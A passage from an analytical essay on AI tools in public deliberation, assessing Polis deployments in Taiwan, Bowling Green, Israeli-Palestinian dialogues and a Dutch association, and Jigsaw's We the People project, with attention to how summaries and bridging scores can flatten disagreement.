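How good a summary looks also depends on what it replaces. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used AI agents to play Swiss lawmakers and had a model write a short bridging statement for each party on 12 measures that went to a popular vote. The statements generally covered more of a party's range of views than its own press releases did, though some parties benefited more than others. Press releases are a weak baseline because parties write them to look united, but officials and voters often rely on texts like these. Real lawmakers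 may also disagree in ways that the agents did not.

### What institutions come to know

Beth Simone Noveck, who studies how governments use technology, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (August 2026) that AI makes it cheap to collect and process comments. The main obstacle for governments, she says, is now knowing how to listen well rather than the cost of listening. Every compression "determines what becomes visible, what disappears and ultimately what institutions come to know". On this view, a council that relies on a summary won't know about a concern the summary leaves out.

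*DOCKET* (2026) tested how well models reflect the comments that different groups send to US agencies about proposed rules, and found that the models expressed a narrow range of mostly procedural views. It argues that a summary with the same slant would give an agency the view of "the median lawyer", which the agency already knew. The argument is plausible, but reproducing a group's views is harder than summarising comments the model has been given.

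Noveck proposes four tests for a summary and also calls for a clear link between what governments hear and what they decide. Current benchmarks partly cover the first two tests and barely cover the others.

| Test | What researchers measure now | What they do not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to what people said | How well a summary represents each opinion | Whether it also contains claims that nobody made |
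| Plurality, including disagreement | Gaps between minorities and others; groups left without a question | Whether a rare but decisive argument survives |
| Traceability to the evidence | Nothing in DeliberationBank or the question audit | Whether a reader can find the comments behind a sentence |
| Contestability by the people represented | Nothing in either | Whether an objection leads to a correction |
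| Link to a decision | Whether people would approve of policymakers using the summary | Whether the summary changed anything |

Designers have proposed or built features that address the untested rows. Small and colleagues suggested having the model cite particular comments and letting participants correct the summaries. The Stanford platform can show which participants' questions most resemble each question sent to the experts, and Jigsaw, a Google unit, ranks participants' own quotes. The Habermas Machine's critique round comes closest to a measured test of contestability, because minority opinions received more weight after members objected to the first draft.

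NCDD is an American network of people who organise public dialogue. According to its piece *What Carnegie California Says About AI's Role in Public Deliberation*, the Carnegie essay also calls for participants to review summaries, and for independent tests that would disqualify a tool for leaving out dissenting views. Such tests would be stricter than any average score, but they need a definition of dissent, or a tool could fail for omitting a trivial comment.

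The 2023 Polis study also suggests a simpler safeguard. A model compares the summary with each comment separately, and an analyst reads the comments that the summary represents worst. On Station Road, the six bridge comments should come near the top of that list, among some jokes and complaints about parking. An analyst could read the first 20 in a few minutes. AI judges are poor at predicting how people will rate a summary, but noticing that it doesn't mention a bridge is easier. Researchers could test this by planting six such comments among 194 real ones, then asking officials who had read only the summary and the list whether the council could go ahead with the lane.

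## The field record of opinion-mapping platforms

Real deployments of Polis and similar platforms offer some evidence, unavailable from laboratory tests, about which statements rank highest when residents argue about their own city or country and what officials do with those statements.

To compare the top statements, we sort them into specific commitments and general goods. A statement is a specific commitment if two people who disagree about the policy could still agree, a year later, on whether anyone had carried it out, as with "repaint the school crossing by September." Otherwise it is a general good, such as "make our roads safer." Some statements are borderline, so the tables give a reason for each choice.

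### Taiwan's consultation on Uber

vTaiwan is a consultation process that Taiwanese officials and volunteer programmers set up after mass protests against the government's style of decision-making. In the summer of 2015 it asked whether UberX, a service in which people drive passengers in private cars, needed "to abide by the same laws as taxi companies". Organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook to reach other people. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, count 1,737 participants. Moderators removed about half of the nearly 200 statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, which left 98.

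Participants formed two opinion groups, roughly for and against Uber. The table sorts the main points that Small and colleagues list as broadly supported across the conversation.

| Statement (shortened) | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers must have liability insurance | Specific | An inspector can ask to see the policy |
| Regulate all transport providers fairly | General | Each side has its own idea of fairness |
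| Supervise taxis better, so that their service matches Uber's | General | No standard of quality |
| Ride-sharing can reduce waste | Neither | A belief that asks nobody to act |
| Ride-sharing offers flexible work | Neither | The same |
| The quality of taxis is uneven | Neither | A complaint without a remedy |

Only one of the six is a specific commitment, and the idea did not come from an ordinary participant. Moats and Tseng's published list of comments shows that the moderator entered two statements about insurance before voting opened, then deleted a participant's near-copy. The call for fair regulation is also under the moderator's account, apparently as a rewording of a participant's comment. Participants still chose to support both statements, but the organisers kept much of the power to set the agenda, which Small and colleagues say Polis aims to shift to participants.

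On 27 August 2015, officials discussed the results with Uber, taxi companies and academics, while nearly 200 people watched online. According to a transcript on archive.tw (2015), the facilitator presented six joint recommendations from Polis and remarked that "some are contradictory and some are in conflict". Broadly, the recommendations were that regulation should be fair and not protect vested interests. The facilitator warned that "vested interests" did not necessarily mean taxis, because UberX also had plenty of resources.

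Everyone could find support for their own position in these results. Uber's representative said that both opinion groups wanted new regulation for a new kind of service. The transport ministry replied that taxi drivers were not a vested interest, since anyone could still join the trade. Taiwan Taxi thought it unfair that its drivers had to charge by the meter while Uber could raise prices at busy times. Fair regulation could mean new rules for Uber, the existing rules for everyone, or looser rules for taxis.

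The demand for insurance led to a more useful exchange. Uber had advertised cover of NT$20 million, and a participant asked which company provided it and whether he could see the policy. Uber's team had not brought the policy, but its lawyer said the minister's office would receive it after the meeting. The lawyer also agreed that professional licences and police checks for drivers were a smaller obstacle than the rules about vehicles. That narrowed the dispute in a way that no vote on separate statements had.

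Audrey Tang, who helped to run vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, says that officials responded to every statement with broad support across the groups and to no others. According to Tang, this standard measures the diversity of a statement's supporters instead of their number. The score also determines which questions officials have to answer, so they could leave a proposal unanswered because one group opposed it, even if it was the main choice facing the government.

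The government then acted over several years:

- **October 2016:** The transport ministry released rules for "diversified" taxis, which passengers book instead of hailing, and promised to keep up its crackdown on Uber's unlicensed cars, according to the Taipei Times (2016).
- **December 2016:** The legislature voted to raise fines for unlicensed ride-sharing sharply, as reported in Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016).
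- **June 2019:** A rule known as the "Uber Clause" stopped the company from offering taxi services through car rental firms, according to Taiwan News.
- **October 2019:** Uber agreed to work with taxi fleets under a government scheme. In Uber's *A Path Forward* (2019), the company called this the second time it had changed its operating model under the government's guidance.

As Tang describes the outcome, Uber is now a registered taxi fleet that never charges less than the metered fare. Taxis no longer have to be yellow, and they may charge more when demand is high.

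It is unclear how much of this came from the consultation. Moats and Tseng say that its consensus entered the legislative process and led the ministry to revise several clauses. The news site City Monitor went further, calling the resulting law "a capitulation by Uber to the full force of public consensus". But at the August meeting the ministry was already arguing that UberX was a taxi business, and said it was discussing a higher grade of taxi. The later rules fit that position at least as well as they fit the votes. None of the six statements in the table settled the central question of whether private cars could carry paying passengers.

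Moats and Tseng also question the division into two camps. The software found four opinion groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two from the third. Comments that simply praised or attacked Uber became common slightly later. The researchers suspect that showing participants two separate groups may have hardened the division, but say they cannot know. The question put to participants may also have hardened it, because people could answer yes or no. Small and colleagues themselves advise against putting specific yes-or-no questions on Polis.

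### Bowling Green, Kentucky

In the 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green, whose comments Claude later summarised, residents were asked what should change to make the area a better place to live, work and spend time. About 2,000 people took part, or 3% of the population, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. The project, a non-profit that develops Polis, credits the high turnout to the local newspaper.

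The published data contain 896 comments. *Computing consensus*, by the linguistic anthropologist Janet Connor (2026), lists the ten comments with the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes. This ranking is simpler than Polis's own score because it ignores passes and opinion groups.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree–disagree | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep developing downtown and the riverfront for recreation | 144–3 | General | Asks the city to go on as before |
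| Involve more citizens in planning; developers have too much say | 143–4 | General | No method or number |
| Consider traffic in every new development | 656–20 | General | Officials can always say they considered it |
| More competition in cable, and no price gouging | 446–14 | General | People will dispute which prices are gouging |
| Offer fibre internet | 214–7 | Specific | Residents can order it or they can't |
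| More competitive internet rates | 481–17 | General | No price |
| The city utility should sell internet service to homes | 606–25 | Specific | Says who must do what |
| More competitive cable rates | 550–20 | General | No price |
| Officials with links to a project should not vote on it | 509–23 | Specific | The minutes show who voted |
| Improve traffic flow, especially on Scottsville Road | 612–29 | General | Names a road but no target |

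By this test, three of the ten statements are specific. A more generous reader could add the one about traffic in new developments, if it means that every application needs a traffic study, and the one about cable competition, if a second company would satisfy it. Specific and general statements scored almost the same. Among people who agreed or disagreed, the three specific ones averaged 96% support and the seven general ones 97%. Half of the ten concern cable and internet service, so a council that read them all would learn about far fewer than ten problems.

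Some popular statements challenged powerful people. Residents accused developers of "calling the shots" and wanted officials with conflicts of interest to abstain, which could mean less money or influence for those people. This is some evidence that broad agreement doesn't eliminate conflict, since a statement can unite most residents by opposing a small group with few votes.

Connor compares these statements with the six consensus statements that Claude wrote from its short summary. None of Claude's is a specific commitment; one, for example, is "We should advocate for better urban planning and transportation options." Claude's statements repeatedly made an unspecified "we" responsible for improving the city, while the residents mostly expected local government to act. The comparison shows how badly this procedure worked, but it does not show what a model would write from the original comments,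 because the summary contained so little detail.

The Computational Democracy Project says residents used the Polis report to hold officials to account, but it does not name any decision that changed.

In 2025 Bowling Green held a much larger exercise. More than 7,700 people contributed 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes. Each person voted on average about 130 times, enough to cover only about 3% of the ideas. No council can respond to each of nearly 4,000 ideas, so the selection rule matters more in an exercise of this size. If only one idea in ten won very broad support, officials would still have almost 400 to choose from.

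Austria combined Polis with a national climate assembly. The public voted online on statements about subjects including energy, housing and consumption, while the assembly's members, chosen by lottery, worked on their own recommendations. Popular statements could inform the members but did not automatically become recommendations. Dong and colleagues found no stable advantage for ambiguous statements in three of the Polis conversations. Their analysis covers the votes, not the recommendations or the government's response. To judge whether the platform influenced policy, researchers would need to trace individual statements through the members' discussions and into government decisions.

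### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, to run a series of dialogues. They treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three sides. Each side first held its own dialogue, with about 100 people across the three, and then around 120 people took part in a joint one. Israeli Jews went first because of the imbalance of power between the sides.

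In the separate dialogues, the organisers asked people which "red lines" they would not cross and which they would not accept the other side crossing. One red line for Israeli Jews was any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023. At a smaller meeting, facilitators and stakeholders from both sides worried that this red line would prevent anyone from discussing why the attack happened. They agreed that "justifying" meant claiming that the attack was morally right, whereas "explaining" meant analysing its causes. The red line applied only to justifying. Their discussion, which took place after the vote, made an ambiguous statement more precise.

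In the joint dialogue, participants wrote messages to world leaders and to people in the region, and voted on one another's messages. Software picked the messages most likely to have support on every side. A GPT-4 model condensed these into ten short statements, and reviewers from both sides checked the wording. The researchers say the model took hours to do work that can take negotiators months. Participants then rated their agreement with every statement and ranked the statements in each list of five. The table gives each statement's place in the ranked vote and the level of agreement on the side that liked it least.

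| Statement (shortened) | Lowest agreement | Place | Type and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | | | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 | Specific: it happens or it doesn't |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 | General: people will dispute what counts |
| Create an international fund for a lasting solution | 93% | 3 | Specific: the fund exists or it doesn't |
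| Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | 94% | 4 | Specific: its delegates attend or they don't |
| Create a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 | Specific: it forms or it doesn't |
| **To people in the region** | | | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 | General: a shared value |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 | Specific: names policies that must stop |
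| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 | Specific: talks begin or they don't |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 | General: leaves the number of states open |
| Create a regional coalition against extremism | 92% | 5 | Specific: it forms or it doesn't |

Seven of the ten pass the test, but it is lenient, since a fund of any size would count. If the test required an amount, a payer or a list of members, the fund and both coalitions would move to the general type, leaving four specific commitments.

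The ranked vote adds information to the agreement scores. The ceasefire demand came fourth out of five on lowest agreement, yet participants ranked it far above the others. It averaged 0.88 on a scale that gives one point for first place, half a point for second and so on, while no other demand scored above 0.33. In the second list, the statement about occupation had the lowest agreement by eight points but came second in the ranked vote. The statement on self-determination had the highest agreement and came fourth.

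Rankings do not always favour concrete demands, though, since the call to condemn violence and promote dignity came first in its list. The researchers averaged the three sides' rankings without publishing them separately, so the statement about occupation may owe its place to strong support on one or two sides.

Konya and colleagues warn that scores based only on agreement "may have a natural bias towards anodyne statements". They base this on experience rather than measurement, and the tests on Polis found no such general pattern. Konya and colleagues' own results could fit either view. The most contested statement was specific and the most widely accepted one was a principle, but nearly all the specific statements had over 90% agreement on every side.

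The wording of the question may also explain why these texts are more specific than those from Taiwan. People invited to make demands of world leaders are being asked for action, while people asked whether Uber should obey taxi law also give their opinions about Uber.

The alliance planned to use the joint letter's five demands to world leaders in its briefings and campaigns. Konya and colleagues do not report a response from any government. They caution that the participants were all peacebuilders, who are likely to be more open to compromise than other Israelis and Palestinians. The participants' agreement shows that people on different sides of a war could endorse the same texts, but it does not predict how the wider populations would vote.

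### A Dutch association rejects the "consensus"

A civic association in a small city near Amsterdam stopped using Polis after one trial. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told Connor that the software had reported consensus although there were "no substantive connections between the statements". He believes that people can reach consensus only by talking in person. The association also worried about data protection, because Polis is American, and decided to build its own alternative.

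His complaint has a mathematical basis. Polis scores each statement separately, so a list of popular statements may not be popular as a whole. Suppose six statements each have 80% support. The 20% who reject each one could be different people, and six times 20% is 120%, so there may be nobody who supports all six. Residents might vote for more buses, wider pavements and lower taxes without anyone having a plan that combines them. The facilitator in Taiwan noticed the same problem when the joint recommendations contradicted each other.

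Very high support for each statement in a short list can guarantee that most participants support the whole list. If everyone votes on ten statements and each has 96% support, at least 60% of people must support all ten. Even then, the statements may be unrelated. An organiser could check whether participants support them as a package by asking them to vote on the whole list.

Connor argues that the developers of Polis have redefined consensus, from something people achieved by discussing a problem to a pattern that software finds in votes. Participants vote on short statements without context and cannot reply to them. If a language model then writes general statements that nobody could object to, people may believe they agree when they have agreed on nothing they could act on. Connor calls such cases "illusions of consensus" and argues that they make it harder for people to press their demands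 on politicians.

This argument is strongest against statements like Claude's, which contain almost nothing to act on. It is weaker against Polis without a language model. In Bowling Green, 606 people voted for the city utility to sell internet service to homes, and 25 voted against. The 606 agreed on a concrete proposal, even though they had not discussed it. Whether to call that consensus is partly a question of definition. In practice, it matters more whether voters would still support the proposal after hearing what it costs, which a single round of votes cannot show.

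Connor based her study on the developers' public talks and writing, press coverage, published data, and her correspondence with de la Rive Box. Nobody at The Computational Democracy Project answered her requests for contact. One association's experience is also weak evidence of how often other users feel the same way.

Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, has given two reasons for not allowing replies. The first is that most people on social media read without writing, whereas voting takes so little effort that everyone can join in. The second is that removing replies produces a table of votes that computers can analyse easily. Connor sees these as different justifications for different audiences, but they are compatible, since the design both brings more people in and limits what they can express.

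Small and colleagues claim less for Polis than some of the press coverage does, describing its output as "a kind of emergent map" of opinion for use in later stages of a process. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, whom Connor counts among the platform's supporters, thinks it can supplement discussion but not replace it. The Taiwanese case fits this view well, since officials used Polis to see where the two groups overlapped, and the meeting then revealed what "fair" left open and which rules Uber could accept. On this view, the Dutch association's mistake would be to expect a conclusion from a tool that supplies material for a discussion, although calling the top results "consensus" encourages that mistake.

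### Who takes part, and which cases become known

All these participants selected themselves, except the members of Austria's assembly, who were invited but still had to accept. In Bowling Green in 2018, 97% of the population did not join the conversation. They may well agree that cable costs too much, but we can't tell from the votes. A bridging score doesn't solve this, because it compares only the groups that took part. Konya and colleagues suggest recruiting a varied group to write the statements, then putting the final vote to a representative sample.

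Organisers also have more influence than the vote counts suggest. They choose the question, write the first statements and decide which later ones to remove. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis depends on "benevolent moderators". Early statements also collect more votes, because later participants can still see them, while early participants miss new statements unless they return. A late proposal could therefore do badly even if most people would have supported it.

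None of these deployments had a comparison group. Taiwan's transport ministry might have written similar rules after an ordinary consultation, or without one. Bowling Green's residents might have named the same problems in a telephone survey. The cases can show that specific statements sometimes win broad support and that officials sometimes act on a subject afterwards, but they can't show that the platform caused the action.

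Successful cases are also easier to find than failures. Journalists and developers have told the Uber story many times. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) praised vTaiwan but reported that politics was keeping it from wider use. Connor found no public criticism like de la Rive Box's, and she learned of his experience only because an employee of a Dutch organisation suggested she contact him.

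Selective publication could make the platforms look more successful than they are. Suppose that 20 of 100 deployments change a policy, and organisers write up all 20 but only eight of the other 80. Of the 28 published cases, 71% would be successes, although the true rate was 20%.

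## Case report: We the People, which ranked quotes and voted on AI-written propositions

We the People, an American project about freedom and equality, asked participants for long answers, which a language model turned into propositions for a vote. On Polis, by contrast, participants vote on short statements that other participants or the organisers write. Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, ran We the People with the Napolitan Institute, a non-profit that the pollster Scott Rasmussen founded in 2024. They planned it for the country's 250th anniversary in July 2026.

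*A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals*, Rasmussen's Townhall column, reports 2,409 participants, with at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts. A recruitment firm sought a sample balanced by sex, age, race and political affiliation, and all participants were paid. The group therefore probably reflects wider opinion better than the Bowling Green volunteers did, though it includes only people willing to complete three rounds of an online survey.

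According to the Napolitan Institute (2025), the conversation took 2,700 hours of participants' time and produced over 1.6 million words. That is about 67 minutes and 660 words per person. Rasmussen said people usually answer an open question in an ordinary poll with one to eight words (Berkness, 2025, *AI-Powered Polling Project Seeks to Map American Voices Before 250th Anniversary*).

The three rounds ran for just over five weeks in September and October 2025. Schirch and Goldberg (2026), in *Visualizing "We the People"*, describe what happened in each (Goldberg works at Jigsaw, so this is partly an insider's account):

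1. Participants answered questions about freedom and equality in their own words, and an AI asked each person follow-up questions about what they had written.
2. The AI summarised the answers as an "opinion landscape", in which participants could read and respond to other people's views.
3. The AI wrote statements meant to express the group's broad consensus, and participants rated them.

### How Jigsaw's tools turn answers into propositions

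Jigsaw has published tools for projects like this, with instructions for each step. Suppose a participant describes growing up poor, then writes, "I'd pay higher taxes so that every kid gets a decent school, even though it leaves me less free to spend what I earn." She has stated a trade-off between freedom and equality and said which she would choose.

Google's Gemini model first finds the topics in all the answers and extracts representative quotes. It might choose her sentence about taxes or a more vivid one about her childhood. Jigsaw suggests that organisers skip the extraction if they want to keep the full context of every response. Answers that fit none of the topics go into an "Other" category, which final reports often exclude. On Station Road, the six comments about the railway bridge could easily end up there.

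Classifier models then score each quote for qualities such as reasoning, personal stories and curiosity. By default, the interactive report shows the highest-scoring quotes first. The software calculates these "bridging scores" from the text of the quotes rather than from votes, so they don't show whether opposing groups agree.

Scoring quotes for reasoning comes closer to rewarding substantive disagreement than scoring them for agreement. The sentence about taxes could rank high even if most participants would refuse to pay. But a personal story can be moving without taking a position, and a blunt objection such as "The bus won't fit under the bridge" contains no story and no curiosity. Jigsaw's instructions don't specify how much each quality counts, so it's hard to predict which of these quotes a reader would see first.

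Another part of the software summarises the quotes under each opinion, combines those into topic summaries, and uses them to write an overview. Gemini writes the propositions separately, and in the published example its input file omits the "Other" responses. An objection that appears only in those responses therefore can't become a proposition.

A simulated jury then predicts how much each participant would agree with each proposition, and the software ranks the propositions by how likely they are to win broad agreement. Gemini might turn the answer about taxes into both "Every child deserves a good school" and "Americans should pay higher taxes so that every child has a good school". The first would almost certainly rank higher, because people who disagree about taxes can all accept it. As with the Habermas Machine, Goodhart's law is most likely to apply at this step.

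The example also enables a setting called "PAV selection", which presumably means proportional approval voting. As on Station Road, this method would protect minorities but wouldn't keep out a popular slogan.

Organisers can also extract a separate list of "nuanced" propositions. The instructions don't define "nuanced", but the list might include propositions that mention a drawback, such as less freedom to spend one's income. Another Jigsaw tool rewrites nuanced propositions in simpler language. In the example, the jury does not assess the simplified versions. If the simpler wording left out the drawback, the predicted support would apply only to the original version.

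### Which of these steps the project used

Jigsaw presents We the People as a test of its approach, but in its instructions it promises to release the code for reproducing the project later. Schirch and Goldberg say that Jigsaw has released code for running and displaying this kind of conversation, but they don't say which settings We the People used. The published tools therefore indicate Jigsaw's general methods but don't establish what it did in this project.

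| Step | Did We the People use it? |
|---|---|
| AI-written follow-up questions | Yes |
| Topics, summaries and quotes | Yes, and people checked the AI's topics |
| Scores that put some quotes first | Unconfirmed; one part of the project's report shows quotes at random |
| AI-written propositions | Yes |
| Simulated jury | Unconfirmed |
| Proportional selection | Unconfirmed |
| List of "nuanced" propositions | Unconfirmed |
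| Final vote by participants | Yes |

The last row matters most for interpreting the results because the published levels of agreement came from people, even if a simulated jury helped to choose the propositions. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* also describes participants voting on propositions that AI had drawn from their conversations.

### The Declaration of American Ideals

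On 23 April 2026, Rasmussen read out the resulting "Declaration of American Ideals" at a meeting of the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia. It has 27 statements, most with over 80% agreement, according to *AI polling*, a Center Square news report republished by the radio station Power 107. Schirch and Goldberg count 26 statements and don't explain the difference.

The first statement is a lightly modernised line from the Declaration of Independence about the rights to "life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness". Another adapts Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, and asks that "the content of our character" should count in judging people and that skin colour should not. The news report quotes four more:

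- People have basic rights from birth, which no government gives them or can take away.
- Freedom is the power to make one's own choices and control one's own life.
- Equality means the same opportunity to succeed through one's own efforts, and does not guarantee the same results.
- "The law should apply to everyone in the same way", whoever they are.

None of these six is a specific commitment by the test applied to the Bowling Green statements, because people who disagreed about policy would also disagree about whether the country had kept to them. But a reporter chose these six, and reporters tend to choose lines that read well, so the other 21 may be plainer or more precise.

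Rasmussen says a statement needed approval from the representatives of at least two-thirds of the congressional districts, meaning the participants who lived there. He doesn't explain how the views of five or six people were counted as a district's approval. If approval took three of a district's five participants, and opinion were the same across the country, a statement with about 59% support would win approval in two-thirds of the districts.

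This rule compares places rather than groups that usually disagree. In March 2026, one of Rasmussen's ordinary polls asked registered voters whether freedom or equality was more important. Freedom won by 62% to 27%, but Democrats chose equality by 48% to 41%, according to Napolitan News Service's *72% Agree That America Was Founded on Freedom, Equality, and Self-Governance* (2026). On the same assumptions, a statement that freedom matters more would carry about 72% of the districts but lose among Democrats. Most of the 27 statements did much better than 62%, so this weakness may not have affected the list.

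Rasmussen said the King line was the only one without "a single congressional district in opposition". With five people per district and a majority needed to oppose, a statement with 80% support would lose about 25 districts by chance, and one with 90% support would lose about four. The King line therefore probably had more than 90% support.

After the reading, a woman in the audience said it was great to hear about agreement on "very general, feel-good kinds of claims", but wondered how the same people would divide on gun control, immigration and the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Rasmussen replied that participants had doubted they would find common ground with anybody, and afterwards were "shocked at how much common ground they found". His reply is evidence that people underestimated how much they shared, but it doesn't answer her question, because the project had not asked them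 about those subjects.

### What the King line leaves open

The statement with the least opposition is a good test of her suspicion. Both sides in each of these disputes could cite it sincerely.

| Dispute | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| May a university consider race in admissions? | No, because that judges applicants by the colour of their skin | Yes, because nobody can judge what applicants have achieved without knowing what racism put in their way |
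| Should states draw some voting districts so that minority voters can elect the candidate they prefer? | No, because that sorts voters by skin colour | Yes, because where other voters reject candidates for their colour, the map has to compensate |
| Should an employer drop a hiring test that far fewer Black applicants pass? | No, because the test marks the same answers the same way for everyone | Yes, if the test doesn't predict good work, because it then excludes Black applicants without measuring merit |

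If readers split evenly over what the line implies for university admissions, that case would have the highest possible DELTA score for ambiguity. But a shop that refused to serve Black customers would violate the line on any reading, and when King gave the speech in 1963, American law still allowed such refusals in many places. Today the line mostly rules out practices that few people defend in public.

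People can also share the ideal while disagreeing about whether the country already meets it. One man Spotlight PA (2026) interviewed called the United States "a meritocracy" in which the best succeed whatever their race. Someone who agrees with him has less reason to want new policies than someone who thinks racism still holds people back. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 86% of registered voters supported the country's founding principles, but only 31% thought the country practised them well.

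The statement that the law should apply to everyone in the same way also leaves a disagreement unresolved on one of the listener's own subjects. A PRRI poll (2026) found that 63% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats favoured President Trump's pardons for more than 1,500 people convicted over the Capitol attack. A supporter who says prosecutors treated those people more harshly than other rioters could vote for the statement, and so could an opponent who says the pardons put the president's allies above the law.

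The statement that equality doesn't guarantee the same results is more definite. It supports one side of an old argument between left and right, and it would count against a policy of equal incomes for all. So the Declaration isn't vague throughout, even in the lines that reached the news.

The King line and the line from the Declaration of Independence were famous long before anyone scored them. Their selection shows that highly quotable text can win votes, but not that it wins because it is quotable. Rasmussen writes that participants reacted to historic statements about freedom and equality during the conversation. If these two were among them, the AI may have repeated lines that people had just read. Some people may also have been voting for King himself. Researchers could separate these effects by giving half the participants an unfamiliar sentence with the same meaning, such as "Nobody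 should treat a person better or worse because of race". Familiarity wasn't essential, since statements without a famous source also made the list.

### Whether it is fair to ask for more

Jigsaw says the project aimed "to identify areas of broad public agreement" on freedom and equality. It achieved that aim, and it seems unfair to fault a survey of shared ideals for not settling gun control. A country may have good reasons to restate what it agrees on. Schirch and Goldberg cite research in which American partisans thought 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when the true figure was about 30%. Accurate news about common ground could reduce that error.

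Other polls suggest that the agreement is real and not a product of the AI. PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250* reports a broad consensus that civic ideals are important to being truly American. In Brookings' *The civic consensus beneath America's political divide*, 63% of Americans agreed that the United States is one nation which should never be divided. But these polls also mean that the project's main finding was not new. Before the project began, Rasmussen's own firm had found that 83% of voters thought America was founded on freedom, equality and self-governance (Napolitan News Service, *83% Say America Was Founded On Freedom, Equality, and Self-Governance*, 2025). An ordinary poll could not supply the project's long answers, in which people explained what they meant by those words.

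The partners announced more than a search for ideals, which weakens this defence. When the Napolitan Institute (2025) launched the partnership in July, it said the conversations would also cover "the most urgent issues of today" and the country's future direction. In November it described the next conversation as one about American values. Neither partner appears to have published results from a conversation about urgent issues. Schirch and Goldberg themselves call the project a promising pilot and want to see the method tested on "even more politically salient topics".

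Rasmussen went well beyond claiming shared ideals when he said at the launch that the United States is not "a 50-50 polarized nation" but "a 10-10-80 nation", with a tenth on each side rejecting the founding ideals. The levels of agreement in the Declaration can't establish this, because a statement had to win broad approval to get in. Approving 27 of 30 statements would show much more agreement than approving 27 of 300, but neither Rasmussen's column nor the news report gives the number voted on. And as with the popular statements on Polis, 80% support for each statement would not mean that the same 80% of people supported them all.

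The organisers could have found a real disagreement without raising guns or immigration, because freedom and equality can conflict. In Napolitan News Service's *66% Say Freedom Is More Important Than Equality* (2025), a December poll, 58% of voters saw such a conflict. Republicans chose freedom over equality by 81% to 14%, and Democrats by only 52% to 44%. Democrats leaned towards equality in the March poll, so their exact balance is uncertain, but the gap between the parties was wide in both polls.

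Asking people to choose between two attractive accounts of the nation has a similar effect. Nationhood Lab (2025), an American research project, asked people whether Americans are united by a commitment to equal rights or by shared history, traditions and character. Equal rights won by 63% to 33%, with 79% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choosing it. Many people would probably have approved of both descriptions if they had voted on each separately, as participants did with the propositions in We the People.

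### Where the project recorded division

The project's interactive report contains more disagreement than the Declaration does. It divides the conversation into four main topics, and readers can open every opinion and the quotes under it. The Napolitan Institute says the opinions include those of a small minority who reject freedom and equality as ideals. Readers can therefore find out what participants disagreed about, but they have to do much of the sorting themselves. The report ends with a graphic in which readers answer questions and watch a circle of like-minded participants grow around them.

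According to Jigsaw's documentation, an earlier version of its software wrote separate summaries of "common ground" and "differences of opinion" for each subtopic. It used the counts of agree, disagree and pass votes to choose statements for each summary, ignored statements with fewer than 20 votes, and cited the ones it used so that readers could check them. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* says that the 2025 Bowling Green report therefore showed "areas of mixed opinion" next to the most popular ideas.

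We the People could have produced the same kind of list from its final vote. The recruiters selected participants partly by political affiliation, so the organisers could have published the propositions on which the parties differed most, along with those that narrowly failed the two-thirds rule. In his column, Rasmussen acknowledges "differences of opinion on a variety of topics" but does not name the topics.

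## Surveys: what participants and the public say about these tools

The organisers of We the People also surveyed participants, and nearly all approved of the process. People who have only heard about AI in public deliberation view it much less favourably in surveys.

### The organisers' figures

In November 2025 the Napolitan Institute announced that 94% of respondents reported "feeling represented in the conversation" and 89% believed such a process lets more American voices be heard. Jigsaw describes what seems to be the same result differently, saying that over 90% felt the summary of the conversation represented their opinions. It also says that nearly 80% felt they better understood other people's views, even when they disagreed.

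A participant may feel represented in a conversation because people like her took part, but to judge whether a summary represents her opinion, she has to compare the summary with what she thinks. Neither announcement gives the question's exact wording, the number of people who answered or the number who left early.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?* reports a more informative figure because it includes a starting point. The share of participants who said they "feel heard by other Americans" rose from 40% to 68%. If the same people answered this question and the one about feeling represented by the conversation, at least 26% of them felt represented but did not say they felt heard.

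The best-known figure from Bowling Green's 2025 consultation is that 83% expected a better plan. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* describes them as "local residents surveyed" who expected the AI-generated report to improve the plan. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas*, a case study written with AI assistance, describes them as participants who had confidence in the exercise as a whole. Jigsaw's guide for organisers mentions a survey of participants and local leaders after the consultation, which supports Apolitical's account of who answered. The 83% figure therefore probably excludes the nine in ten residents who did not take part.

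None of these accounts gives the number of respondents or the exact question. The organisers collected no demographic information, according to the Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*, so nobody can check whether the respondents were representative of the town's residents. The 83% were also making a forecast about a plan that nobody had written yet.

### Why feeling represented is a weak test

People who leave a process rarely answer the survey at the end. According to Power 107, We the People told participants at the start that there would be three rounds and that AI would be used, so anyone who disliked either could decline or drop out. If 3,000 people had begun, 2,409 had finished, and 94% of those who finished felt represented, that would be about 75% of those who began. The 3,000 is invented, but the organisers could publish the real number.

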